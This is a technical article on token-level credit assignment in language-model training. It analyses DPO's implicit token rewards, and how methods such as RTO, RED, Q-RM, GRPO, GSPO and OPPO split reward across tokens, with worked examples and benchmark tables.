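DPO multiplies the gradient of every token in a response by the same coefficient, but training changes the probabilities of some tokens more than others. Compared with the reference policy, the trained model may make one token ten times less likely and leave the next unchanged. The implicit reward of a single token, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$, measures this change. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) argues that these rewards are a form of token-level credit. At the optimum, each one equals the token's advantage under the optimal policy.

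### From a reward to an optimal advantage

The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one choice. The token-level version applies the same reasoning at every token, working backwards from the last. Let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward for a token, which may be zero until the response is complete. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards, after subtracting the KL penalty. This value is zero once the response has ended.

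At the last token, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them, exactly as DPO does for whole responses. At earlier tokens the same solution holds if the reward also includes the value of what follows, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$. This gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

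Together with the definition of $Q^*$, these are the soft Bellman equations. They are "soft" because $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum over the possible next tokens, and it approaches the value of the best one as $\beta$ shrinks. (Rafailov and colleagues include the term $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in $Q^*$, which makes their formulas look different but leads to the same policy.)

Taking the logarithm of the first equation gives the main result:

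$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The left-hand side is the token's implicit reward and the right-hand side is its optimal advantage. When we add these up over a response, the intermediate values cancel, as they do for ordinary advantages, and only the starting value remains:

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

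In a comparison, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels just as $Z(x)$ did, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that for any token-level reward function, there is a policy whose implicit rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy.

### Advantage under an optimal policy

An optimal advantage can differ greatly from the advantage that PPO estimates, because the optimal advantage is calculated as if the best possible policy will write the rest of the response. In the pens example, suppose the reference policy has the chances of success used earlier, which were 0.6 at the start and 0.7, 0.1 and 0 after the three steps. If the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a state with chance $p$ of success has the optimal value $V^* = \beta \log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta})$.

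| Step | Advantage under the reference policy | Optimal advantage, $\beta = 1$ | Optimal advantage, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12" | +0.1 | +0.08 | +0.015 |
| "20 − 12 = 6" | −0.6 | −0.63 | −0.19 |
| "6 / 2 = 3" | −0.1 | −0.16 | −0.77 |

At $\beta = 1$, the bad subtraction gets most of the blame, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the division does, because the optimal policy could have repaired the mistake. One in ten continuations from "20 − 12 = 6" succeeds, and making those continuations almost certain incurs a KL penalty of only about $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$. The value after the mistake is therefore still 0.77, and it falls to zero at the final step.

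So even a perfectly trained DPO model may not assign low rewards to the tokens where a person would see the error. How closely the two match depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the differences in reward.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the token-level Bradley-Terry formula, and that both responses start from the same prompt and are complete. It also assumes that each token determines the next state. If something else affects the next state, such as a user's reply mid-conversation, the intermediate values no longer cancel exactly. *DPO Meets PPO* derives the extra term, which is the difference between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state that actually follows.

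The policy must also be optimal for that reward, which is a much stronger condition. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward function, although that function may not be smooth or well behaved. Even a model with random weights therefore has implicit rewards that equal optimal advantages, though for a reward function that nobody would want to optimise. The theorem shows that a DPO model can represent correct token-level credit, but Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that whether it learns that credit depends on the training data.

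### Many splits fit the same pair

The DPO loss uses only each response's total reward, so several ways of splitting that total across tokens can fit the same pair. For example, in a problem with two-token answers, the first token is the result of the subtraction, "8" or "6", and the second is the final answer, "4" or "3". The reference policy gives each option a probability of 0.5 at both positions. The dataset contains one pair, in which "8 4" is preferred to "6 3", and $\beta$ is 1.

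| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "8" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "4" after "8" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "3" after "6" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Implicit rewards of "8" and "4" | +0.59, 0 | 0, +0.59 | +0.41, +0.18 |
| Implicit rewards of "6" and "3" | −1.61, 0 | 0, −1.61 | −0.69, −0.92 |

All three policies give "8 4" a probability of 0.45 and "6 3" a probability of 0.05, so each predicts the recorded preference with 90% confidence and has a loss of 0.105. But policy A puts all the credit on the subtraction, policy B puts it all on the final answer, and policy C divides it between the two.

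Gradient descent still produces one particular split. If training can adjust the logits at each position independently, a small first step from the reference policy puts two-thirds of the new margin on the first token and one-third on the second. The first token gets more because both responses contribute to the gradient for the choice between "8" and "6", while only one contributes to the gradient for each later choice. The split would be the same whichever token the labeller had objected to.

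#### What more varied pairs add

The three policies make different predictions about responses that the pair doesn't contain. When "8 3" is compared with "6 4", policy A predicts a 90% preference for "8 3", policy B 10% and policy C 60%. One more label of this kind would be evidence against at least one of them. A comparison of "8 4" with "8 3" would isolate the second token, because the first is the same in both.

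If we had accurate preference probabilities linking all four responses, only one policy would fit them. The comparisons would fix the ratios between the response probabilities, and those probabilities must add up to 1. The response probabilities determine the probability of each token, and therefore every implicit reward. We still couldn't tell from the data which token the labeller had rewarded. This ambiguity is harmless, because moving reward from one token to another without changing any response's total changes neither the comparisons nor the optimal advantages.

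Real datasets are far less complete than this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a prompt often has just one labelled pair. Any further information about credit has to come from other prompts, through the model's shared weights. Suppose wrong subtractions appear in thousands of rejected responses, each followed by different text. Making wrong subtractions less likely in general reduces the loss on all those pairs, while making one particular later phrase less likely helps with only a few. Shared weights can therefore favour the correct split of credit, but they can also favour a wrong one if rejected responses also tend to have a certain layout or tone.

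#### Pairs that differ only where it matters

If DPO's credit assignment depends on the preference pairs, it should improve when the two responses in each pair have fewer irrelevant differences. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with DPO-BMC in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. GPT-4 rewrites only the undesirable parts of the rejected response, using the original chosen response as a guide. The rewritten response then replaces the original chosen response in the pair.

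DPO-BMC also gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses. It multiplies each such token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by

$$w_t = 1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)},\ \delta\right)$$

and leaves the weight at 1 for all other tokens. The best setting in their question-answering tests was around $\delta = 3$, which gives differing tokens weights between 2 and 4. The gradient treats the weights as constants. Unlikely tokens get the most weight in both responses, because Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of an incorrect passage usually has a low probability and the tokens after it have higher ones. In the pens response, "6" would get a larger weight than the predictable text that follows from it.

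The researchers tested the two changes separately, using Llama 2 7B for question answering and maths and Llama 3 8B for chat. The chat column gives win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically judged benchmark.

| Training | Question answering | Maths | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Token weights, original pairs | 62.5% | 48.8% | 17.7% |
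| Rewritten pairs, no token weights | 63.4% | 49.1% | 20.6% |
| Both | 65.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Better pairs helped more than token weights in all three columns, as the two-token example would suggest. However, GPT-4's rewriting may also have improved the chosen responses. Another version avoids this problem by keeping the original chosen response and using a worse rewrite of it as the rejected response. With token weights, this version scored 64.6% on question answering, 48.7% on maths and 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Compared with token weights on the original pairs, closer matching helped in question answering and chat but not in maths.

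When the model produced rejected responses by continuing the first part of a chosen response, results were slightly worse than with standard DPO in all three areas. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to superficial similarity between the responses. Some of the continuations may also have been good answers that were wrongly labelled as rejected.

### Examples of token rewards

The published examples are mixed. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. One post's writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and received an offer of 38,000. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 dollars and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards were low on both false details and changed little elsewhere. The first error did not prevent a low reward on the second. In summaries of other posts, the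 rewards were also low on the invented details "busted knee" and "iPhone".

Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies. The test is also favourable, because the two summaries are nearly identical and the errors plainly contradict the post.

Jiang and colleagues found a less encouraging result in a pair of responses to a prompt to sort five numbers in descending order and give the first number in the sorted list. DPO gave the tokens nearly uniform rewards, although it gave lower rewards to a few wrong ones, including "13". Jiang and colleagues' method gave higher rewards to important words such as "descending order".

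In a GSM8K example from *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the DPO model gave high rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but not to important amounts such as "$7" and "$133".

Researchers chose these examples to support an argument or to show the benefits of their own method, so they don't establish how often DPO's token rewards are right. Accuracy on whole pairs doesn't establish this either, because the total reward can be higher for the chosen response even when the rewards for individual tokens are wrong. On held-out data, Jiang and colleagues found that DPO's total implicit reward was higher for the chosen response in 72.2% of pairs, compared with 73.6% for DPO-BMC.

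Because a probability can't exceed 1, a token's implicit reward can't exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$. If the reference policy already gives "12" a probability of 0.99 after "4 × 3 =", its reward at $\beta = 0.1$ is at most about 0.001, while a wrong token's reward has no lower limit. The penalty for an error can therefore be much larger than the reward for a correct step that was already likely under the reference policy.

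### Searching with a DPO model

The theory also implies that, if the policy is optimal, searching for the most probable response is equivalent to searching with the reward and the optimal value function. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, using five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam.

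With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward. The improvement at five beams agrees with the theory but is only indirect evidence for it, because beam search can also help a model whose token-level credit is poor.

### Reusing the implicit rewards in PPO

Another way to test the token rewards is to train a new policy on them. The method in *DPO Meets PPO*, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), first trains a DPO model and then runs PPO with that model's implicit rewards. Each token of a new response receives

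$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and the second term is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives a score from a small reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback. Further runs kept the same rewards but gave them later, at the end of each sentence or of the whole response. In the last row's run, the final token's reward cancels the DPO total, so the rewards for the whole response add up to just the reward model's score. The figures are win rates adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

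| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, rewards paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, all rewards paid at the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO token rewards, DPO total cancelled at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Giving the rewards earlier made a large difference, although their total stayed the same. With an exact value model, the timing would have made no difference, because moving reward along a response changes the values by the same amount and leaves every advantage unchanged. The early rewards must therefore have helped PPO work with an imperfect value model. They provide part of the information that the value model would otherwise have to learn from the final score.

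The last row suggests that the timing of the DPO rewards matters more than DPO's score for the whole response. That row's lead over plain PPO is harder to interpret, because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion.

RTO also matched PPO's performance with about one-eighth of the data, a result the paper supports with a theoretical argument. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, finding the best response from whole-response scores alone can take $A^H$ attempts. Token rewards reduce this to $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$, where $\xi$ is small if an ideal policy gives its most likely response a high probability. But the proof assumes that the token rewards are the ideal policy's log-probabilities, so it shows how much accurate credit would help without establishing that DPO provides it.

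### Token rewards from an ordinary reward model

RTO's gains don't necessarily mean that DPO's token rewards are accurate, because much cruder ones can help too. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, take an existing reward model, score the response after every token, and use the change in score as the token's reward:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response, so subtracting it doesn't change the optimal policy. RED requires no further training of the reward model, but it relies on that model's unreliable scores for unfinished text.

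Li and colleagues compared PPO with and without RED on a question-answering dataset. RED raised the average reward-model score for all three base models, but GPT-4's judgements were less consistent. The table shows how often each trained model won and lost against the model it started from.

| Base model | PPO, wins and losses | PPO with RED, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
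| Llama 3 8B | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |

RED clearly improved the oldest model. With the other two, it mostly turned ties into roughly equal numbers of wins and losses.

Li and colleagues then added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total fixed. Even when the noise had the same standard deviation as the rewards, training went better than with a single reward at the end. A higher benchmark score after adding token rewards is therefore weak evidence that those rewards identify the right tokens.

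How the reward is split still affects performance. Attention-based credit, another method in the same experiments, divides the reward according to the reward model's attention to each token. With LLaMA 7B, it reached an average reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for plain PPO and 3.48 for RED. Li and colleagues caution that RED can't accurately reward individual reasoning steps, so they expect it to be of limited use for maths and programming without specialised data.

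### A separate model for token rewards

Chen and colleagues argue that one network shouldn't both generate text and supply token rewards. A policy may be confident in a wrong answer, and dividing by the reference policy's probability can produce extreme values. Their Q-function reward model (Q-RM) is a separate network that gives each token a raw score, $Z(s_t,a_t)$. It learns from preference pairs by comparing the average scores of the two responses:

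$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta(\bar Z_w - \bar Z_l) - \gamma\big)$$

The derivation starts from the same soft Bellman equations, but leaves out the term that would normalise the scores over the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming the optimal policy is almost deterministic. They also use the constant $\gamma$ in place of an offset that varies between pairs. PPO then uses $Z(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ as the advantage, without GAE.

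Q-RM doesn't make the split of reward across tokens unique. Raising one token's score and lowering another's by the same amount in the same response leaves the average unchanged, and without normalisation Q-RM has even fewer constraints than DPO to rule out a wrong split. If its token scores are better, it must be because the network generalises better across pairs.

For the maths experiments, the researchers trained each reward model from Llama 3 70B Instruct on the same pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used its scores to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. They trained the policy with PPO and with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without a value model. The figures show accuracy with one attempt per problem.

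| Source of rewards | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | 66.3% | 27.2% | 67.6% | 29.6% |
| DPO's implicit rewards | 68.7% | 27.4% | 68.5% | 26.6% |
| Q-RM | 72.2% | 33.0% | 72.1% | 34.5% |

The policy scored 63.1% on GSM8K and 27.6% on MATH before this training. DPO's implicit rewards therefore helped on GSM8K but not on MATH, which is harder and has many more steps that can go wrong. Training the small policy directly with DPO gave 68.2% and 29.8%, so extracting token rewards from a much larger DPO model and running PPO brought no overall benefit over direct DPO.

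The PPO baselines may have been weak because Chen and colleagues used a discount of 0.9 and $\lambda = 0.8$. With these settings, only about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ of the final reward directly reaches a token 100 places earlier, which severely disadvantages methods that give a single score at the end. But Q-RM's lead was about as large with REINFORCE, so these settings can't explain all of it.

The differences were smaller in chat. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO's length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% with one score per response, 25.8% with DPO's implicit rewards and 26.1% with Q-RM. With REINFORCE, DPO's implicit rewards did worse than one score per response (24.5% compared with 26.5%), and Q-RM reached 27.1%.

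Chen and colleagues also checked how often each reward model scored the better GSM8K solution higher overall. Q-RM was less accurate on this test than either alternative, yet it produced the best policies.

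## Online training with one credit for the whole response

Many online methods sample several responses to the same prompt, compare their scores, and give every token of a response the same coefficient. They use neither token rewards nor a value model. Two of the best known are RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath work and later used it for DeepSeek-R1.

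### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar R$, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

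It then puts this number into PPO's clipped objective. If $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio between the new and old probabilities of token $t$ in response $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in that response, GRPO maximises the following, minus a KL penalty:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

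If six of ten responses to the pens problem are correct, the coefficients are as follows, leaving the division by length aside for now.

| Coefficient on every token | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| RLOO | +0.44 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | +0.82 | −1.22 |

As Lambert describes, RLOO adds up the KL penalties over the response and subtracts the total from the reward, so one unusual phrase lowers the coefficient on every token. GRPO instead keeps a separate penalty term for each token in the loss.

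### Why one coefficient can work

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies. RLOO's baseline meets this condition because it uses only the other responses, which the policy sampled independently. The group mean violates it by including the response's own reward, but with $G$ responses per prompt this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which is 0.9 for ten responses. That factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

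With fresh samples, the response-level gradient equals the gradient with true token advantages on average, but it has higher variance. Suppose five of the ten responses begin with "4 × 3 = 12", and each of those has a 0.7 chance of ending correctly. If the baseline is 0.6, the expected total push on the step is 5 × 0.1 = +0.5. But if two or fewer of the five succeed, which happens about 16% of the time, the total is negative. Another 31% of the time, exactly three succeed and the pushes cancel. A single group therefore reinforces this correct step only slightly more than half the time, so training needs many prompts and updates to average out the noise.

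DPO on fixed pairs has no such guarantee. Its coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is not a reward minus an independent baseline, and the responses it trains on don't change as the policy changes. Even if the first update points in the right direction on average, later updates may not.

### Normalisations that break the guarantee

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. With a right-or-wrong reward, it changes the size of the expected gradient for each prompt but not its direction. If the chance of success is $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division most increases the gradients for prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. GRPO then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times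 as much under this objective as raising one from 50% to 51%.

If only one response in ten is correct, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards raises that response's coefficient from 0.9 to 3.0. This extra weight may be desirable. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, avoids the bias toward prompts whose rewards vary little, but Lambert points out that it also gives less weight to hard problems with a rare success, which may be among the most informative. When all ten responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero under either version, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

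Dividing by response length is a more serious departure, because the length depends on the response whose gradient it scales. With a coefficient of −0.6, each token gets −0.003 in a wrong 200-token response and −0.0015 in a wrong 400-token response. Longer wrong responses are therefore penalised less per token, while correct responses are reinforced more per token when they are shorter. Lambert warns that such biases, depending on their direction, can make a model overthink or discourage strategies that need more tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead, which only rescales the gradient. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, so all tokens count equally within one update. That total still depends on the sampled responses, but any one response affects it little in a large batch.

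### Are response-level rewards all you need?

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They assume that every token has a true but unobservable reward, and that a response's score is the sum of these rewards. By their theorem, training on the total alone gives the same expected gradient as training on the true token rewards.

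The proof treats past rewards as a baseline. If a grader gives one point for each correct step in the pens response, the multiplication earns 1, the bad subtraction 0 and the division 1. Ordinary policy-gradient training would credit the subtraction with 1, the total from that step onwards. Training on the whole response's total credits it with 2. The extra point came from the multiplication, which the policy had already written, so it would be the same whatever subtraction the policy chose. Its contribution to the gradient therefore averages to zero, like that of any baseline that depends only on the state.

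He and colleagues conclude that PPO, GRPO and RLOO all have a "token-level modeling capability", which they define as having an unbiased gradient. This is different from giving tokens different credit. RLOO meets the definition even though all tokens in a response share one coefficient, while PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ and an inaccurate value model strictly does not, because its gradient is biased. He and colleagues note that an inaccurate value model causes bias when $\lambda$ is low.

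The theorem also doesn't show that token rewards are useless. True token rewards would remove noise from the coefficients. He and colleagues acknowledge that state-dependent baselines, such as PPO's, are likely to give a smoother gradient, and they expect PPO to have an advantage over GRPO and RLOO if its value model is well initialised. They also propose TRePO, which estimates values from sampled continuations, much as VinePPO does.

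It also matters that the response's score equals the sum of the token rewards. If a solution reaches the correct answer of 4 dollars through two errors that cancel, a check of the final answer gives it full marks, but a grader of individual steps would not. The grader's marks then contain information that the final score lacks and that averaging final scores cannot recover. He et al. recommend adding such marks to the response's total. This preserves the expected gradient but adds unnecessary noise, because later tokens are also credited with marks earned before them.

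They write that normalisation leaves the expected gradient unchanged and acts like a change in the learning rate. That is roughly true when the whole batch shares one standard deviation, but GRPO computes one for each prompt, so in effect each prompt gets its own learning rate.

### Credit and the importance ratio

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ in GRPO's objective also varies from token to token. It corrects for the change in the policy since the response was generated, whether or not the token helped, so it isn't a form of credit.

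GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean:

$$\rho_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Suppose the token ratios in a correct four-token response are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the clipping limit is 1.2. GRPO drops the gradient of the first token and keeps the other three. GSPO's ratio is about 1.11, so all four tokens keep their gradients, with the same coefficient. If two of the ratios were 1.6 and two were 1, GSPO's ratio would be about 1.26, so GSPO would drop the gradients of all four tokens, while GRPO would drop only those of the two tokens with ratio 1.6.

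According to Lambert, the method is meant to improve stability. In long responses and in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, a single extreme ratio can dominate an update, or clipping can remove the gradients of scattered tokens. A correction for the whole response also seems to suit a reward for the whole response, but this correction is approximate. The exact one is the product of the token ratios, and the method takes the root of that product to keep the number manageable. CISPO instead keeps the token ratios and limits their size without dropping any token's gradient. Both methods use GRPO's advantages, so neither improves credit assignment.

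### Sound steps in wrong responses

Even with an unbiased gradient, training can still penalise correct steps in a particular wrong response. In the group of ten, all four wrong responses have a negative coefficient on every token, so any that contain "4 × 3 = 12" push that step's probability down. Such misplaced penalties must be common. In the VinePPO experiments, most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success, so most tokens in a wrong response have a true advantage near zero but still receive the full penalty.

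Some of these penalties cancel within the group. Before division by length, the coefficients add up to zero (6 × 0.4 = 4 × 0.6), so if all ten responses open with the same words, that opening gets no net update, as in a DPO pair. Dividing by length upsets this balance. If the six correct responses have 200 tokens each and the four wrong ones have 400, the shared opening gets a positive net update, whether or not it is good.

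A negative coefficient acts on the softmax in the same way in every method, so the mechanism behind likelihood displacement in DPO also exists in GRPO. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong response can lower that of a similar token in a correct one. Online sampling should limit the damage. The squeezing effect is strongest for improbable text, and GRPO penalises text that the policy has just generated, which is rarely very improbable. If a sound step does become less likely, later samples that contain it will still succeed more often than average, so the expected update will raise its probability again. Training on a fixed dataset lacks this correction, and online training loses it if the step becomes so rare that the policy stops sampling it.

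### Scoring each step

Several methods keep online sampling but replace the single coefficient shared by the whole response with finer-grained ones. A process reward model, trained on human grades or automatic labels such as Math-Shepherd's, scores each reasoning step. According to Lambert, GRPO can use these scores by normalising them and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that follow.

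Suppose the model scores the three steps of the failed pens response 1, 0 and 1, and the group's scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The normalised scores are +0.5, −2 and +0.5. Each token's credit is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so the division tokens get +0.5, the subtraction tokens −1.5 and the multiplication tokens −1. The correct division now gets positive credit, but the correct multiplication is still penalised for the subtraction error that follows it. Summing also rewards padding, because each additional easy step adds +0.5 to the credit of every earlier token.

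Scoring individual steps requires step labels and a second model to read every response. Zhang regards the resulting scores as proxies for credit unless someone checks them against sampled continuations or interventions. A step can be correct without making success more likely. Zhang's survey does not rank the published credit assignment methods by their results, because their experiments differ too much.

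### Using the correct answer as evidence

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, obtain token-level credit from an answer key, without training a value model or sampling continuations. The method uses the same ratios as TPPO, between a token's probability in successful responses and its probability in failed ones. TPPO trains a network to estimate them. OPPO estimates them by scoring every token twice, once normally and once with the correct answer $y^*$ in the prompt:

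$$\log \lambda_t = \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, y^*) - \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The scorer $\hat\pi$ can be the policy itself or a larger frozen model. The share of correct responses in the group, pulled slightly towards one half, gives the starting value. OPPO then adds up the log-ratios along the response, converts each running total into a probability, and takes the change at each token as its raw advantage:

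$$A_t = \sigma(\ell_t + \log \lambda_t) - \sigma(\ell_t) \approx V_t(1-V_t)\log \lambda_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the running total in log-odds and $V_t = \sigma(\ell_t)$. The factor $V_t(1-V_t)$ is largest when $V_t = 0.5$ and close to zero once success or failure looks certain, so late tokens in a response that seems bound to fail get little credit or blame.

OPPO's formula is approximate because its denominator is the token's ordinary probability, which mixes successful and failed responses, rather than its probability in failed responses alone. In the pens example, the wrong subtraction has an ordinary probability of 25%, compared with about 3.6% in successful responses and 75% in failed ones. Even with a perfect scorer, the ratio would therefore be 1 to 7 instead of 1 to 21. The estimated chance of success would fall from 0.7 to 0.25 instead of 0.1, and the credit for the mistake would be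 −0.45 instead of −0.6. The approximation is more accurate when failure is already likely, because failed responses then make up most of the mixture.

OPPO also discards the sign of the raw advantage and keeps only its size, so every token's credit is positive in a correct response and negative in a wrong one. A step that raised the chance of success by 0.1 therefore gets −0.1 if the response later fails, although a final normalisation subtracts the group's mean and can flip the sign of small values. When Li and colleagues kept the original signs, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 43.0%, compared with 49.5% for the full method and 46.4% for GRPO. They found that the log-ratios became extreme on tokens with only a superficial connection to the answer. Avoiding penalties on good tokens in wrong responses seems to require a more reliable signal.

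The researchers trained two models of about 4 billion parameters on 40,000 maths problems. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. SDPO uses similar answer-based evidence but does not keep a running total.

| Benchmark | GRPO | SDPO | OPPO, policy as scorer | OPPO, 32B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 54.0% | 56.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
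| AIME 2024 | 46.4% | 48.2% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.2% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

When the policy was its own scorer, OPPO beat GRPO by 1.5 to 4.5 points on all seven benchmarks for both models and needed one extra forward pass per response. The larger scorer increased the gains, but some of that increase is probably distillation from a stronger model. The consistency across benchmarks is better evidence than the 3.1-point gain on AIME 2024, which amounts to about one of its 30 problems.

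Much of the gain comes from the running total. With the log-ratios alone, accuracy was 73.6% on MATH-500 and 46.5% on AIME 2024, hardly better than GRPO. Li and colleagues also report that the estimated chances of success partway through a response are well calibrated. But as with the explained variance of a value model, differences in difficulty between problems could produce much of this calibration even if the method doesn't identify the right tokens.

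OPPO needs a known correct answer, so in this form it doesn't apply to open-ended chat.

### Masking parts of the reasoning

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) look for important calculations by hiding parts of a response. Their code selects up to ten spans, such as equations and sentences, and replaces one at a time with padding tokens. The policy then recomputes the probability of the final answer. The more that probability falls, the more weight the span's tokens get, within a range of 0.5 to 4. These weights multiply the response's usual coefficient in DAPO.

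The measure tends to score calculation higher than commentary. Chains of equations made up 28.3% of the most important spans and 2.5% of the least important. But importance is measured against the response's own answer, whether right or wrong, so the method doesn't separate correct steps from mistakes. In a wrong response with a coefficient of −0.6, the most important span gets −2.4 and the least important −0.3. If the final "3" in the pens response depends on "4 × 3 = 12" as well as on the bad subtraction, the method penalises both more heavily than DAPO would.

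Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K, with three random seeds each. Their controls were random weights and weights inverted to be highest for the least important spans.

| Model | Masking weights | Plain DAPO | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

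The gains over DAPO were 0.8 to 1.1 points, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. Inverted weights, used as a control, did worst on all three models, which strengthens the case for the method. Masking increased the run time by 32–74%. Khandoga and colleagues argue that faster learning can offset this, because their method reached DAPO's final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps. But that comparison overstates the saving if DAPO's accuracy levelled off well before step 500.

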